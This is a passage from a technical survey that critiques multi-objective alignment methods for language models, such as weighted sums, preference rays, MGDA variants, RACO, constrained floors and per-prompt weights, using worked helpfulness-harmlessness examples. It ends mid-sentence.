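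At the ends of the front, the ray adds nothing. For a preference of (1, 0), an example's distance from the ray is its shortfall on helpfulness, so the nearest examples also have the highest weighted scores. Any difference between the two versions there must come from the filter or random variation in training.

The two rules also select examples from the whole dataset, so the two sets can differ in their prompts as well as their responses. If one set contains more dangerous questions than the other, the resulting models may differ for that reason alone.

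### How scoring affects the comparison

MORLHF and MODPO were each tested on only 5 preferences because they require so much computation, and having fewer points lowers their hypervolume. On a straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), measured from (0, 0), 5 evenly spaced points give a hypervolume of 0.375 and 11 give 0.45. That 20% increase is too small to explain the gap between MORLHF and ParetoHqD. Rewarded Soups and MOD were tested on 11 preferences and still did worse than MORLHF.

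A larger concern is that the reward models that selected ParetoHqD's training data also scored its responses. The competing methods also used reward scores in training, so they had some of the same advantage. But the size of that advantage can differ greatly between methods. Lee and colleagues found that the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed when the method was scored by reward models it hadn't been trained with. In both of the sample conversations that compare all six methods, ParetoHqD's reply to a harmful request ends with links to general advice websites. A separate judge would help show whether people find these links useful or the reward models merely score them highly.

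The choice of metric can also favor one encoding. Lee and colleagues report an average inner product, which is the weighted sum that MORLHF trains on, averaged over the preferences tested. *UniARM* (2026), which describes a reward model for steering responses during generation, reports the same metric. At equal preference, this metric ranks A above B, so a method that delivers the balance specified by a ray scores lower. Measuring distance from the ray would have the opposite bias.

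Hypervolume doesn't favor either encoding in this way. However, *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take a preference as input, notes that a policy can achieve a high hypervolume by getting close to the front only some of the time. A high hypervolume therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable enough for a user who makes only one request.

The studies also cover a narrow range of models. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues were still using Llama-2 7B, HH-RLHF and the same GPT-2 reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. Agreement among these studies doesn't show that the results hold for larger or newer models.

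### Changing the rule within one training method

A comparison is easier to interpret when the training procedure stays the same and only the rule for combining rewards changes. Panacea compared weighted sums with Tchebycheff scalarization this way and found little difference in hypervolume. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods, including these two, using the same reinforcement learning procedure.

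Lu and Jiang trained models on math problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the weighted sum ended at an accuracy of about 0.36, while the smooth Tchebycheff rule reached 0.44. Lu and Jiang's own method, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 0.42, but the Tchebycheff responses were three to four times as long as those from this method. The Tchebycheff rule gained accuracy but lost conciseness, which isn't clearly a better trade-off.

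With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weighted sum had a more serious disadvantage compared with the Tchebycheff rule. It was the only method under which accuracy fell substantially from its peak while other objectives improved. This problem disappeared when Lu and Jiang switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the benefit of a nonlinear rule depended on both the model and the algorithm. Lu and Jiang tracked whether objectives rose or fell during training, so their results don't show which rule covers more of the Pareto front.

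### MINT: choosing by the weaker score

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, apply a nonlinear rule to the choice of training examples. Their method, released in August 2026, is meant for conversations in which a model has to make progress on a task and treat the other person well. Training has four steps:

1. At each turn of a conversation, generate eight candidate responses.
2. Have a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B, score each candidate from 0 to 1 for task progress and for emotional quality.
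3. Prefer the candidate whose lower score is highest and reject the one whose lower score is lowest. Break ties by the sum of the scores, and discard the pair if the lower scores differ by less than 0.25.
4. Train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Tu and colleagues place this rule at one end of a family of averages:

$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p+b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the lower score counts more, and in the limit only the lower score matters. In the running example, B overtakes A and C once $p$ drops below about 0.76, so even a fairly small departure from the ordinary average can favor a balanced response.

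MINT doesn't take a user's preference as input. Apart from its tie-break, its rule is the Tchebycheff rule with equal preference and an ideal point of (1, 1), because a response's largest shortfall from that point is 1 minus its lower score. MINT applies this rule to single responses, so it would select B, as a ray would.

Tu and colleagues tested the method on emotional support conversations and on price negotiations from Craigslist. The models responded to real conversations that they hadn't seen in training. For emotional support, the comparison model was trained to imitate human supporters. For negotiation, it was Gemma-3-27B without further training.

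| | Emotional support, before | Emotional support, MINT | Negotiation, before | Negotiation, MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lower score | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| Average gap between scores | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.177 | 0.135 |

In the emotional support test, MINT raised task progress from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. On 79% of 406 turns, the lower of its two scores was above the comparison model's lower score.

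These results show that a model can learn from pairs chosen by their weaker score. They don't show that this works better than a weighted sum, because Tu and colleagues didn't train a model on pairs chosen by weighted sum. Training on the best of eight candidates can improve both scores under many rules for choosing the best.

The rule rewards overall quality as well as balance. The rejected response is not always the most lopsided one, although Tu and colleagues describe it that way. Between candidates scoring (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2), MINT rejects the first, which is perfectly balanced but poor on both objectives. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding bad responses.

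Another limitation is that the same language model chose the training pairs and scored the results. Tu and colleagues report that MINT was more balanced than the human supporters, but this finding is based on that model's scores rather than ratings from people who received support.

In longer simulated conversations, the benefits were less consistent. In emotional support, MINT's lead in the lower score over the model that had imitated human supporters was 0.235 on the first turn and averaged 0.145 over ten turns. MINT also scored well above the original Llama model on the first turn, but its average over the whole conversation was lower, at 0.292 compared with 0.315. In negotiation, MINT's lead shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns.

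Tu and colleagues conclude that MINT helps in proportion to how imbalanced its starting model is. Their turn-by-turn results don't consistently support this. In the negotiations, the comparison model's average gap between scores grew from 0.136 over the first three turns to 0.292 over all eight, while MINT's lead shrank from 0.025 to 0.001. In the emotional support conversations, MINT had a larger average gap over ten turns than the model that had imitated human supporters (0.239 against 0.196), even though it did better on both objectives.

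### An experiment that would isolate the encoding

Tu and colleagues stored all the candidates and their scores, so testing another selection rule would require only new training pairs and another training run. A fuller experiment could use such a collection to compare weights and rays directly:

1. Generate many responses to each prompt and score them all with the same reward models.
2. For each prompt, choose training examples by weighted score, distance from the ray and largest weighted shortfall, each with and without the Pareto filter.
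3. Train the same starting model on each set, with the same number of examples, training steps and preferences. Repeat the training several times to measure random variation.
4. Score the new responses with human judges and with reward models that played no part in the selection.

Choosing examples separately for each prompt would ensure that every model trained on the same questions. Reporting how often the rules chose different responses would also be useful. If weights and rays led to the same response on 90% of the prompts, any systematic difference between the models would have to come from the other 10%.

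The experiment should compare the full range of results that each encoding can produce. It shouldn't judge a weight vector of (0.7, 0.3) by whether it gives the same result as a ray with the same values, because the numbers mean different things in the two encodings. Evenly spaced weights could put the weighted method at a disadvantage in this comparison. Jiang and colleagues offer one way to choose better weights and point to another, Optimistic Linear Support, which uses the solutions found so far to choose the next weights.

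Researchers should measure coverage and control separately. For a stored set of responses, they can calculate the true Pareto front and report hypervolume as a share of the best possible value, as *GraphAllocBench* does for its simpler problems. They should report scores for individual responses as well as averages.

If scalar weights with the filter covered as much of the front as the ray with the filter, the filter would explain ParetoHqD's wider coverage. If the ray still did better on a convex front, researchers could repeat the test with fewer examples per preference to see whether overlapping training sets caused the difference. If the ray did better only on prompts with a concave front, researchers would need to count how many real prompts have one.

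## Are poor trade-offs caused by the encoding or by the training method?

Training can produce a poor trade-off even when the weights express exactly what a user wants. With a KL penalty, each set of weights has a single best policy. If the model can represent that policy but training ends with one that scores worse under the same weights, the training method is the cause. Several recent methods therefore still combine objectives but change how each training step combines them.

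### When objectives conflict over the parameters

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises an objective fastest. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.8, 0.6) for harmlessness. These gradients conflict because a small step along either one lowers the other objective.

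Training on a weighted sum multiplies each objective's gradient by its weight and adds the results. To find how the combined update affects an objective, we take the dot product of the update and that objective's gradient.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Combined update | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.10, 0.30) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.64, 0.12) | +0.64 | −0.44 |

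Equal weights improve both objectives, but weights of (0.8, 0.2) lower harmlessness. At this point in training, only helpfulness weights between about 0.44 and 0.56 improve both.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects to weighted losses mainly because they can miss updates that would improve every objective. But a step that lowers harmlessness isn't always a mistake. Under weights of (0.8, 0.2), the update raises the weighted score by 0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.42, so it makes the trade-off the user asked for. Later steps can raise harmlessness again. Conflict affects the final model only if training gets stuck, stops too early or settles on a worse solution than it could have found.

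### The shortest combined update

Multiple-gradient descent (MGDA) replaces the user's weights with coefficients that it chooses again at every step. With $g_i$ as the gradient for objective $i$, it looks for the shortest combined update:

$$\min_{c}\; \Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

In the example, both gradients have length 1, so the coefficients are equal and the update is (0.1, 0.3), which raises both objectives at the same rate. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* proves that this holds generally for very small steps, as long as both coefficients are positive.

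If the shortest update has length zero, the model is Pareto-critical. This means that there is no direction $d$ in which a small change would improve every objective at once:

$$\text{no } d \text{ satisfies } \; g_i \cdot d > 0 \; \text{ for all } i$$

Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto-critical, but a Pareto-critical model can be far from optimal. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives an example with two losses. The second loss is at its minimum of zero everywhere on a circle, and the first loss is lowest at one point on that circle. The second loss's gradient vanishes on the circle, so every point there is Pareto-critical, even though only one minimizes both losses. When MGDA reached the circle, training stalled because it gave almost all the weight to the second loss, which was already at its minimum.

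MGDA's formula contains no user preference, so the trade-off it reaches depends only on the starting model and the gradients.

Gradient lengths strongly affect MGDA's update. Suppose the harmlessness gradient is ten times shorter, at (−0.08, 0.06), because harmlessness is already close to its best value. MGDA then gives harmlessness 92% of the weight, even though it has the least room to improve, and the update shrinks to a length of about 0.06.

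### Balancing objectives without a stated preference

Gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO) corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest combination. In the example with the short gradient, dividing by length makes the coefficients equal again and restores the update (0.1, 0.3). Helpfulness then improves ten times as fast as harmlessness, in proportion to the lengths of the original gradients.

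In tests with Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, GAPO scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, compared with 7.3 and 5.9 for MGDA. A method that starts with equal weights and adjusts them during training scored 6.9 and 6.1. But the comparison in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* doesn't include fixed equal weights, so it doesn't show how much GAPO improves on the simplest alternative.

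MGDA-Decoupled instead divides each gradient by its current loss when it chooses the coefficients, then applies those coefficients to the original gradients. An objective with a large remaining loss and a small gradient gets more weight, because it is probably farther from its best value. On the problem with the circle, this method reached the shared optimum in 265 steps. Fixed equal weights reached the same point in 1,201 steps, so the choice of method affected only the speed.

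MGDA's guarantee of improving every objective no longer holds when the two stages use different gradients. For example, if the original gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) and the remaining losses are 1 and 2, MGDA-Decoupled chooses coefficients of about 0.32 and 0.68, and the resulting update makes the first objective worse. The problem is smaller when the losses are similar, as they are at the start of DPO training.

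Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested MGDA-Decoupled on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with four objectives: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They measured the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the best response available for each prompt. MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on every objective with both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. They tested statistical significance against the starting model, not against equal weights. They point out that these objectives overlap and that a strong KL penalty makes the gradients more alike, so the objectives may have conflicted little in this experiment.

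Finding MGDA's coefficients takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters, since each objective has its own gradient. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids most of this computation with a method called PAMA. PAMA works with advantages, which estimate how much better a choice was than the policy's average choice. It sets negative advantages to zero and then finds the combination closest to zero, which is the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness gets a combined advantage of 0.2, and if either were negative, the combined advantage would be zero.

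PAMA's rule can miss changes that would improve both objectives. In the running example, suppose the policy returns the full answer (A), the partial answer (B) and the refusal (C) equally often, for an average of about 0.47 on each objective. A and C are each below average on one objective, and B is below average on both, so PAMA's rule makes no update when applied to one response at a time. Yet returning B less often and A and C more often would raise both averages. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-critical point, but the proof applies to objectives that leave out negative advantages.

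"Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models" trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to write movie reviews that score high on sentiment and length. Over eight runs, its method, PAMA, did better than a weighted sum on both objectives. The paper attributes this to the weighted sum's fixed weights, but a version of MGDA that also adjusts its coefficients did no better than the weighted sum. Part of PAMA's gain may therefore come from removing negative advantages, and a fair test would remove them from the weighted method too.

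### Keeping the user's weights

The preference-aware form of GAPO, called P-GAPO, brings back the user's preference values $\lambda_i$ but drops the search for the shortest update. Instead, it takes a weighted sum of gradients that all have length 1:

$$\text{update} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}$$

The gradients in the first example already have length 1, so P-GAPO with a preference of (0.8, 0.2) produces the same update, (0.64, 0.12), as plain weights and lowers harmlessness by the same amount. P-GAPO corrects for differences in gradient length but not for conflict between gradients.

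It also has trouble stopping at a compromise. At a trade-off on the front where each objective could still improve on its own, the two gradients point in opposite directions. Under a preference of (0.8, 0.2), the two parts of the update have lengths of 0.8 and 0.2, so they can't cancel, and training continues toward full helpfulness. With exact gradients and two objectives, it can stop at such a point only if the preferences are equal. Otherwise, the final trade-off depends partly on how long training lasts.

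In the experiments, P-GAPO mostly gave better results than plain weights at helpfulness preferences of 0.4 and 0.6, while plain weights were slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. To save memory, P-GAPO used gradients from only the model's last layer.

RACO, a method Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, stays closer to the user's weights. It trains on a separate DPO loss for each objective and needs no reward models. Each step starts with the ordinary weighted update, $g_0$, and adds a correction that favors the objectives $g_0$ would serve worst. The correction's length is a fraction $c$ of $g_0$'s length.

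In the example with weights of (0.8, 0.2), the correction points entirely along the harmlessness gradient. When $c$ is 0.4, the update becomes (0.43, 0.28), and harmlessness falls by 0.18 instead of 0.44. When $c$ is 0.7, the update becomes (0.28, 0.39), which improves helpfulness by 0.28 and harmlessness by 0.02. Chen and colleagues chose a $c$ of 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model.

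The correction can go too far. It mixes the objectives' gradients using coefficients $p_i$, and an objective that matters little to the user can receive a large one. RACO therefore clips each coefficient at the user's weight:

$$\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$$

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two completely opposed objectives and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Without clipping, the first objective gets a coefficient of 0.69, and the correction points partly against the weighted update. With clipping, the correction and the weighted update point in almost the same direction.

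With exact gradients and small enough steps, RACO provably settles only at points that are Pareto-critical and where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss also stops where that gradient is zero. RACO can take a different path and reach a better one of several such points, but the weights still determine where it can stop.

### What RACO changed in practice

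Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives favored opposite responses. When the weights were unequal, plain weighting generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front for every model in this test. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference near equal weights.

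The RACO experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5.1 compared the responses, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness. The table shows how often a response from a model trained with RACO beat one from a model trained with plain weights.

| Helpfulness weight | Qwen 3, instruction-tuned | Qwen 3, base | Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | Gemma 3, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
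| 0.2 | 64% | 58% | 48% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 64% | 49% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 54% | 55% | 70% |

RACO's win rate was above 50% in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The percentages match counts out of 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. But with so few prompts, two equally good models would often produce win rates from 39% to 61%, and only three of the results fall outside that range. The overall pattern favors RACO, but most individual differences could be due to chance. RACO also had an extra setting, $c$, that could be adjusted for each model.

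### The debate in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning had already debated whether special optimizers are better than weighted sums. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) compared MGDA and several other optimizers with the simplest option, adding up the losses with equal weights. No optimizer consistently did better than this on image recognition or reinforcement learning tasks. Where one did, ordinary ways of preventing overfitting and stabilizing training closed the gap.

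One of the optimizers, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. Its designers argued that training slows severely when gradients conflict and differ greatly in length and the loss is sharply curved. Kurin and colleagues suggest that such optimizers may help by reducing overfitting. They found that several earlier papers had reported results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier to miss. In their own experiments, they used validation data to choose a model and separate test data to score it.

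Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that weighted sums can miss some balanced solutions whatever the weights. They studied linear networks in which all tasks share one layer and each task has its own final layer. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best result at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, which any positive weights can reach. With fewer units, the tasks must share limited capacity, and some balanced solutions can lie on inward-curving parts of the front that no weights reach. Changing the optimizer can't fix this, because these solutions don't minimize the weighted loss under any weights.

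Hu and colleagues analyzed a shared layer with one unit, under some technical assumptions. They found that weights can cover the whole front if and only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. The signs themselves don't matter, because each task's final layer can reverse them. With two tasks, reversing one is always enough to remove a negative correlation, so weights can reach every trade-off. With three tasks that are all negatively correlated with one another, reversing one fixes two of the pairs but leaves the third negatively correlated, so weights miss part of the front.

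In one experiment, a one-unit network was trained to predict three torques of a robot arm. Across 100,000 random sets of task weights, the solutions clustered around those that did well on only one or two tasks. MGDA and a version of it that needs less compute each found a balanced solution that was not among them.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* cites this analysis as evidence that weighted sums are inherently limited, but the result doesn't transfer directly to its experiments, which used only two objectives and a language model that samples its responses. Hu and colleagues show that choosing at random between two networks fills the dents in the trade-off front, and a sampling policy can do something similar. Their theory also covers only linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. They don't dispute the experiments in which weighted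 sums did well, and they call for a theory that explains those results in modern networks.

Later work hasn't settled the debate. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that weights can miss parts of a front but cites many large experiments in which they matched or beat the special optimizers. It treats the effort of finding good weights as the main open problem and proposes a way to find them in one training run. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) proves that, in one example, gradient descent on a weighted sum fails to reach the preferred solution from some starting points.

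*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared weighted sums with the Tchebycheff rule in small reinforcement learning problems. The Tchebycheff rule did better in one experiment and weighted sums did better in the other. Under both rules, many different weights led to the same solutions. In the first experiment, a method that keeps many policies during training found almost the entire front, so part of the difficulty came from training a separate policy for each set of weights.

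### Separating the two causes

Vári-Kakas and colleagues distinguish between moving closer to the front and moving along it to a chosen trade-off, which helps identify the cause of a poor result. If the model could have reached a policy that dominates its own, that policy has a higher score under every set of positive weights, so training failed to find it. Much of the evidence against weights in language-model experiments is of this kind, including stalled training and models that another method beats on every objective.

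A better optimizer can't fix the remaining problems. It can't break the ties that weights leave on a straight front, or select a balanced response when extreme ones have a higher weighted sum. If the model reaches the policy with the highest weighted sum and the user still wants a different trade-off, the user needs different weights or a different encoding.

Researchers could separate the two causes by reporting each model's score on the weighted objective it was trained to optimize. If a new method scores higher than plain weighting, it has optimized that objective better. If it scores lower but users prefer its responses, the weights didn't express what those users wanted. In the example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, plain gradient descent reached a weighted loss of 0.20 after 100 steps, compared with 0.22 for RACO. RACO did better on the objective weighted 0.05, so someone who preferred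 its result would have wanted that objective to have a larger weight.

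## Can either encoding represent real conflicts between human values?

Even if training gives each user the best possible policy for their stated preference, a weight vector still fixes a single exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a preference ray still fixes a single ratio between their shortfalls. People's values are often less uniform. A person may refuse to go below a certain level of safety, want different things in different conversations, disagree with other people, or find that neither of two options is better. Researchers have proposed ways to handle each case, and several of the proposals let an algorithm choose the weights.

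### Limits that must not be traded

With positive weights, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of harmlessness. A ray doesn't limit that loss either, since the ray for a 70/30 preference passes through (0.64, 0.16) and continues downward. A developer can limit it with a constraint, by maximizing one objective and requiring the others to stay above a floor.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, base their method, MOPO, on such floors. They doubt that users think in weights and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply. MOPO solves

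$$\max_\pi \; P_{\text{main}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_k(\pi) \ge b_k$$

Here $P_k(\pi)$ is the probability that an annotator who judges only objective $k$ prefers the policy's response to a comparison response. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness requires the model to win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons.

Algorithms usually enforce a floor by turning it into a multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a general form in which some objectives have ordinary weights $w_k$ and others have floors $b_j$:

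$$s_\lambda(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y) + \sum_j \lambda_j\,\big(r_j(x,y) - b_j\big), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. The update raises the multiplier of any objective whose average score is below its floor and lowers the multiplier of any objective above its floor, though never below zero. For given multipliers, the floors subtract the same constant from every response's score, so the policy maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in which each multiplier is a weight that the algorithm finds.

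The table applies this to the running example, with helpfulness as the main objective, a floor on average harmlessness, a uniform starting model and $\beta = 0.1$. We get the weights by rescaling $(1, \lambda)$ to sum to 1, which leaves the policy unchanged if we also divide $\beta$ by $1 + \lambda$.

| Floor on harmlessness | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Equivalent weights | Average reward vector |
|---|---|---|---|
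| 0.1 | 0.76 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.89, 0.10) |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.69, 0.30) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.49, 0.50) |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.29, 0.70) |

Evenly spaced floors give evenly spaced results, although the corresponding weights barely differ. The user specifies part of the outcome, and the algorithm computes the exchange rate. Units also matter less, because if we double every harmlessness score and the floor, the multiplier halves and the policy stays the same. Without a KL penalty, a floor of 0.3 leads to (0.7, 0.3), a mixture that no weights make the unique optimum.

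But a floor on the average is too weak for a limit that must never be traded away. With the floor at 0.3, the policy in the table returns the full answer (A), whose harmlessness is zero, 66% of the time. It meets the floor by refusing often enough to compensate. A floor on every response would rule out A, leaving the partial answer (B) as the most helpful response. MOPO and the framework of Li and colleagues both place their floors on averages.

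The search for the multiplier can also be unstable. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) warns that multiplier methods often satisfy constraints weakly or oscillate. In the running example without a KL penalty, a multiplier just below 1 makes the policy answer everything, and one just above 1 makes it refuse everything. Harmlessness may average near the floor over the training run, but the developer releases the final model, which could be at either extreme. Li and colleagues add a prediction of the next step to both the policy and multiplier updates, and prove that the final policy then converges to the best one that meets the floors. They assume that some policy exceeds every floor by some margin. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

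MOPO's formula uses fixed floors, but the right thresholds are usually unknown, so the practical algorithm regularly resets each one to a fraction of an earlier policy's performance. If the fraction is 0.9, a model that only just meets its floors could fall from winning 60% of harmlessness comparisons to 54% and then to about 49%. MOPO does guard against a different risk, overly optimistic estimates from limited data, by applying each floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

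In a test with three objectives on a 7-billion-parameter model, MOPO scored higher than PARM, a competing method that takes weights as input, on helpfulness (0.39 versus 0.31) and humor (0.22 versus 0.17). It scored lower on harmlessness (0.17 versus 0.23), the objective that a developer would be most likely to protect with a limit. In the two-objective tests with the small model phi-1.5, MOPO's lead over PARM on helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller than the standard deviation across runs.

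### Importance that depends on the question

Someone who wants a full answer about bread may want a cautious one about drug doses. A fixed weight vector or ray applies the same trade-off to both questions. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter, a small network that maps each prompt to a weight vector.

The adapter learns from existing preference data. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues take the response that annotators preferred, score it with every reward model, and convert the scores into target weights:

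$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favor the highest score. The idea is that annotators preferred the response because it balanced the objectives well, so its scores should show the right balance.

This inference is doubtful. Suppose annotators preferred a response scoring (0.9, 0.3) on helpfulness and harmlessness to one scoring (1.0, 0.2). They gave up some helpfulness for the same amount of harmlessness, so their weight on helpfulness must be below 0.5. With $\tau$ at 1, the formula sets it to 0.65. Under that weight, the rejected response scores 0.72 and the preferred one 0.69, so the target reverses the preference it was derived from. The formula also depends on the zero point of each reward model's scale. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score leaves all comparisons between responses unchanged, but it raises the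 target weight on helpfulness to 0.83.

Liu and colleagues still report large gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four qualities from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge. The first column shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | MORLHF, equal weights | MORLHF, weights per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 34.08% | 44.83% | 50.35% |
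| Arena-Hard, win rate | 48.5% | 44.2% | 63.5% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.71 | 7.20 | 7.93 |

The equal-weight model did worse than simple fine-tuning on two of the three benchmarks, so it may be a weak baseline. The four qualities, which include honesty and truthfulness, also overlap more than they conflict. A test on HH-RLHF did involve a real conflict. In responses to a request for equal weights, training on the adapter's weights instead of random ones raised harmlessness from 0.34 to 0.57 and helpfulness from 2.00 to 2.10.

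*Preference Orchestrator* also presents a theorem as proof that adaptive weights are superior. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the best policy, and the bound for adaptive weights shrinks to zero as the training data grows. But the true gap can be large even when its lower bound is zero, so the theorem, as stated, doesn't prove that adaptive weights are superior, which would require an upper bound.

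*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, trains the weight network and the language model together. In each round, the network outputs weights for a prompt, and the model responds under those weights, then learns to reproduce the highest-scoring 70% of the responses. The weight network learns from two signals: how well its weights help the model predict those top responses, and how close its weights are to targets computed from reward scores with the formula above.

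On HH-RLHF, Meta-Aligner's curves for harmlessness against helpfulness and for helpfulness against humor lay outside those of competing methods. In the most telling test, replacing the learned weights during training with weights taken directly from reward scores worked worse than replacing them with random weights. Xu and colleagues computed these scores from the model's own responses, whereas the earlier method, Preference Orchestrator, uses responses that people preferred, so the result casts doubt on the formula but doesn't refute that method. A weakness of Meta-Aligner is that its first signal favors weights the model can use easily, and nothing ensures that these match what a user wants.

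Neither method changes which responses a weighted sum can select on a single prompt. With responses A, B and C, the adapter can pick the full answer for one question and the refusal for another, but never the partial answer. Its weights also depend on the prompt, not the person. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that even the field's pluralist methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

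### A theorem in favor of adding people up

When people disagree, the strongest argument for weighted sums comes from economics. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a society must value outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities if it meets three conditions:

1. Each person ranks lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
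3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

$$U_{\text{society}} = c + \sum_i a_i\, u_i$$

The reasoning resembles the argument about mixing policies. By the third condition, society's valuation depends only on the list of individual utilities. That valuation and the individual utilities are all expected utilities, so mixing two lotteries averages each of them with the same weights. The valuation must therefore be a linear function of the list. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, every $a_i$ is positive.

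The theorem doesn't determine what the $a_i$ should be. Multiplying one person's utilities by 2 and halving that person's $a_i$ changes nothing, so equal weights mean little until someone decides how to compare utilities between people.

It also supports weighted sums of people's utilities, not of reward scores. To apply it to helpfulness and harmlessness, we would have to replace people with objectives in the third condition, and many reasonable preferences would violate that version. Consider a user who values a response at the lower of its two scores. One lottery gives A or C with equal probability, and another gives a perfect response, (1, 1), or a useless and harmful one, (0, 0), also with equal probability. Each objective has a 50% chance of scoring 1 in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equal on each objective, but this user values the first at 0 and the second at 0.5.

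The economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known fairness objection in 1967. Suppose half the users care only about helpfulness, half care only about harmlessness, and one policy must serve them all. With equal weights, always answering in full, always refusing and flipping a coin all have the same total. Diamond held that the coin flip is better because it gives everybody a chance. If he is right, society shouldn't rank lotteries by expected utility, and the second condition fails. Harsanyi replied that social decisions should meet the same standard of rationality as individual ones.

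### Protecting the worst-off group

A weighted sum can also leave a minority with nothing. If 90% of users care only about helpfulness, weighting all users equally always favors the full answer, which gives an average utility of 0.9 but leaves the other 10% of users with 0.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that ordinary RLHF has a similar effect. When a single reward model fits everyone's comparisons, it learns an average of the groups' preferences in proportion to their size. They prove a lower bound on how much a group $u$ loses compared with a policy trained for it alone:

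$$\text{loss}_u \;\ge\; c\;\frac{\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinct its preferences are, and $c$ depends on the reward model and the policy. The loss is larger for small groups with unusual preferences. In an experiment with movie reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about conciseness. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

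The proposed remedy has two stages. An algorithm first sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each, alternating between the two until the groups settle. Training then maximizes the reward of whichever group does worst:

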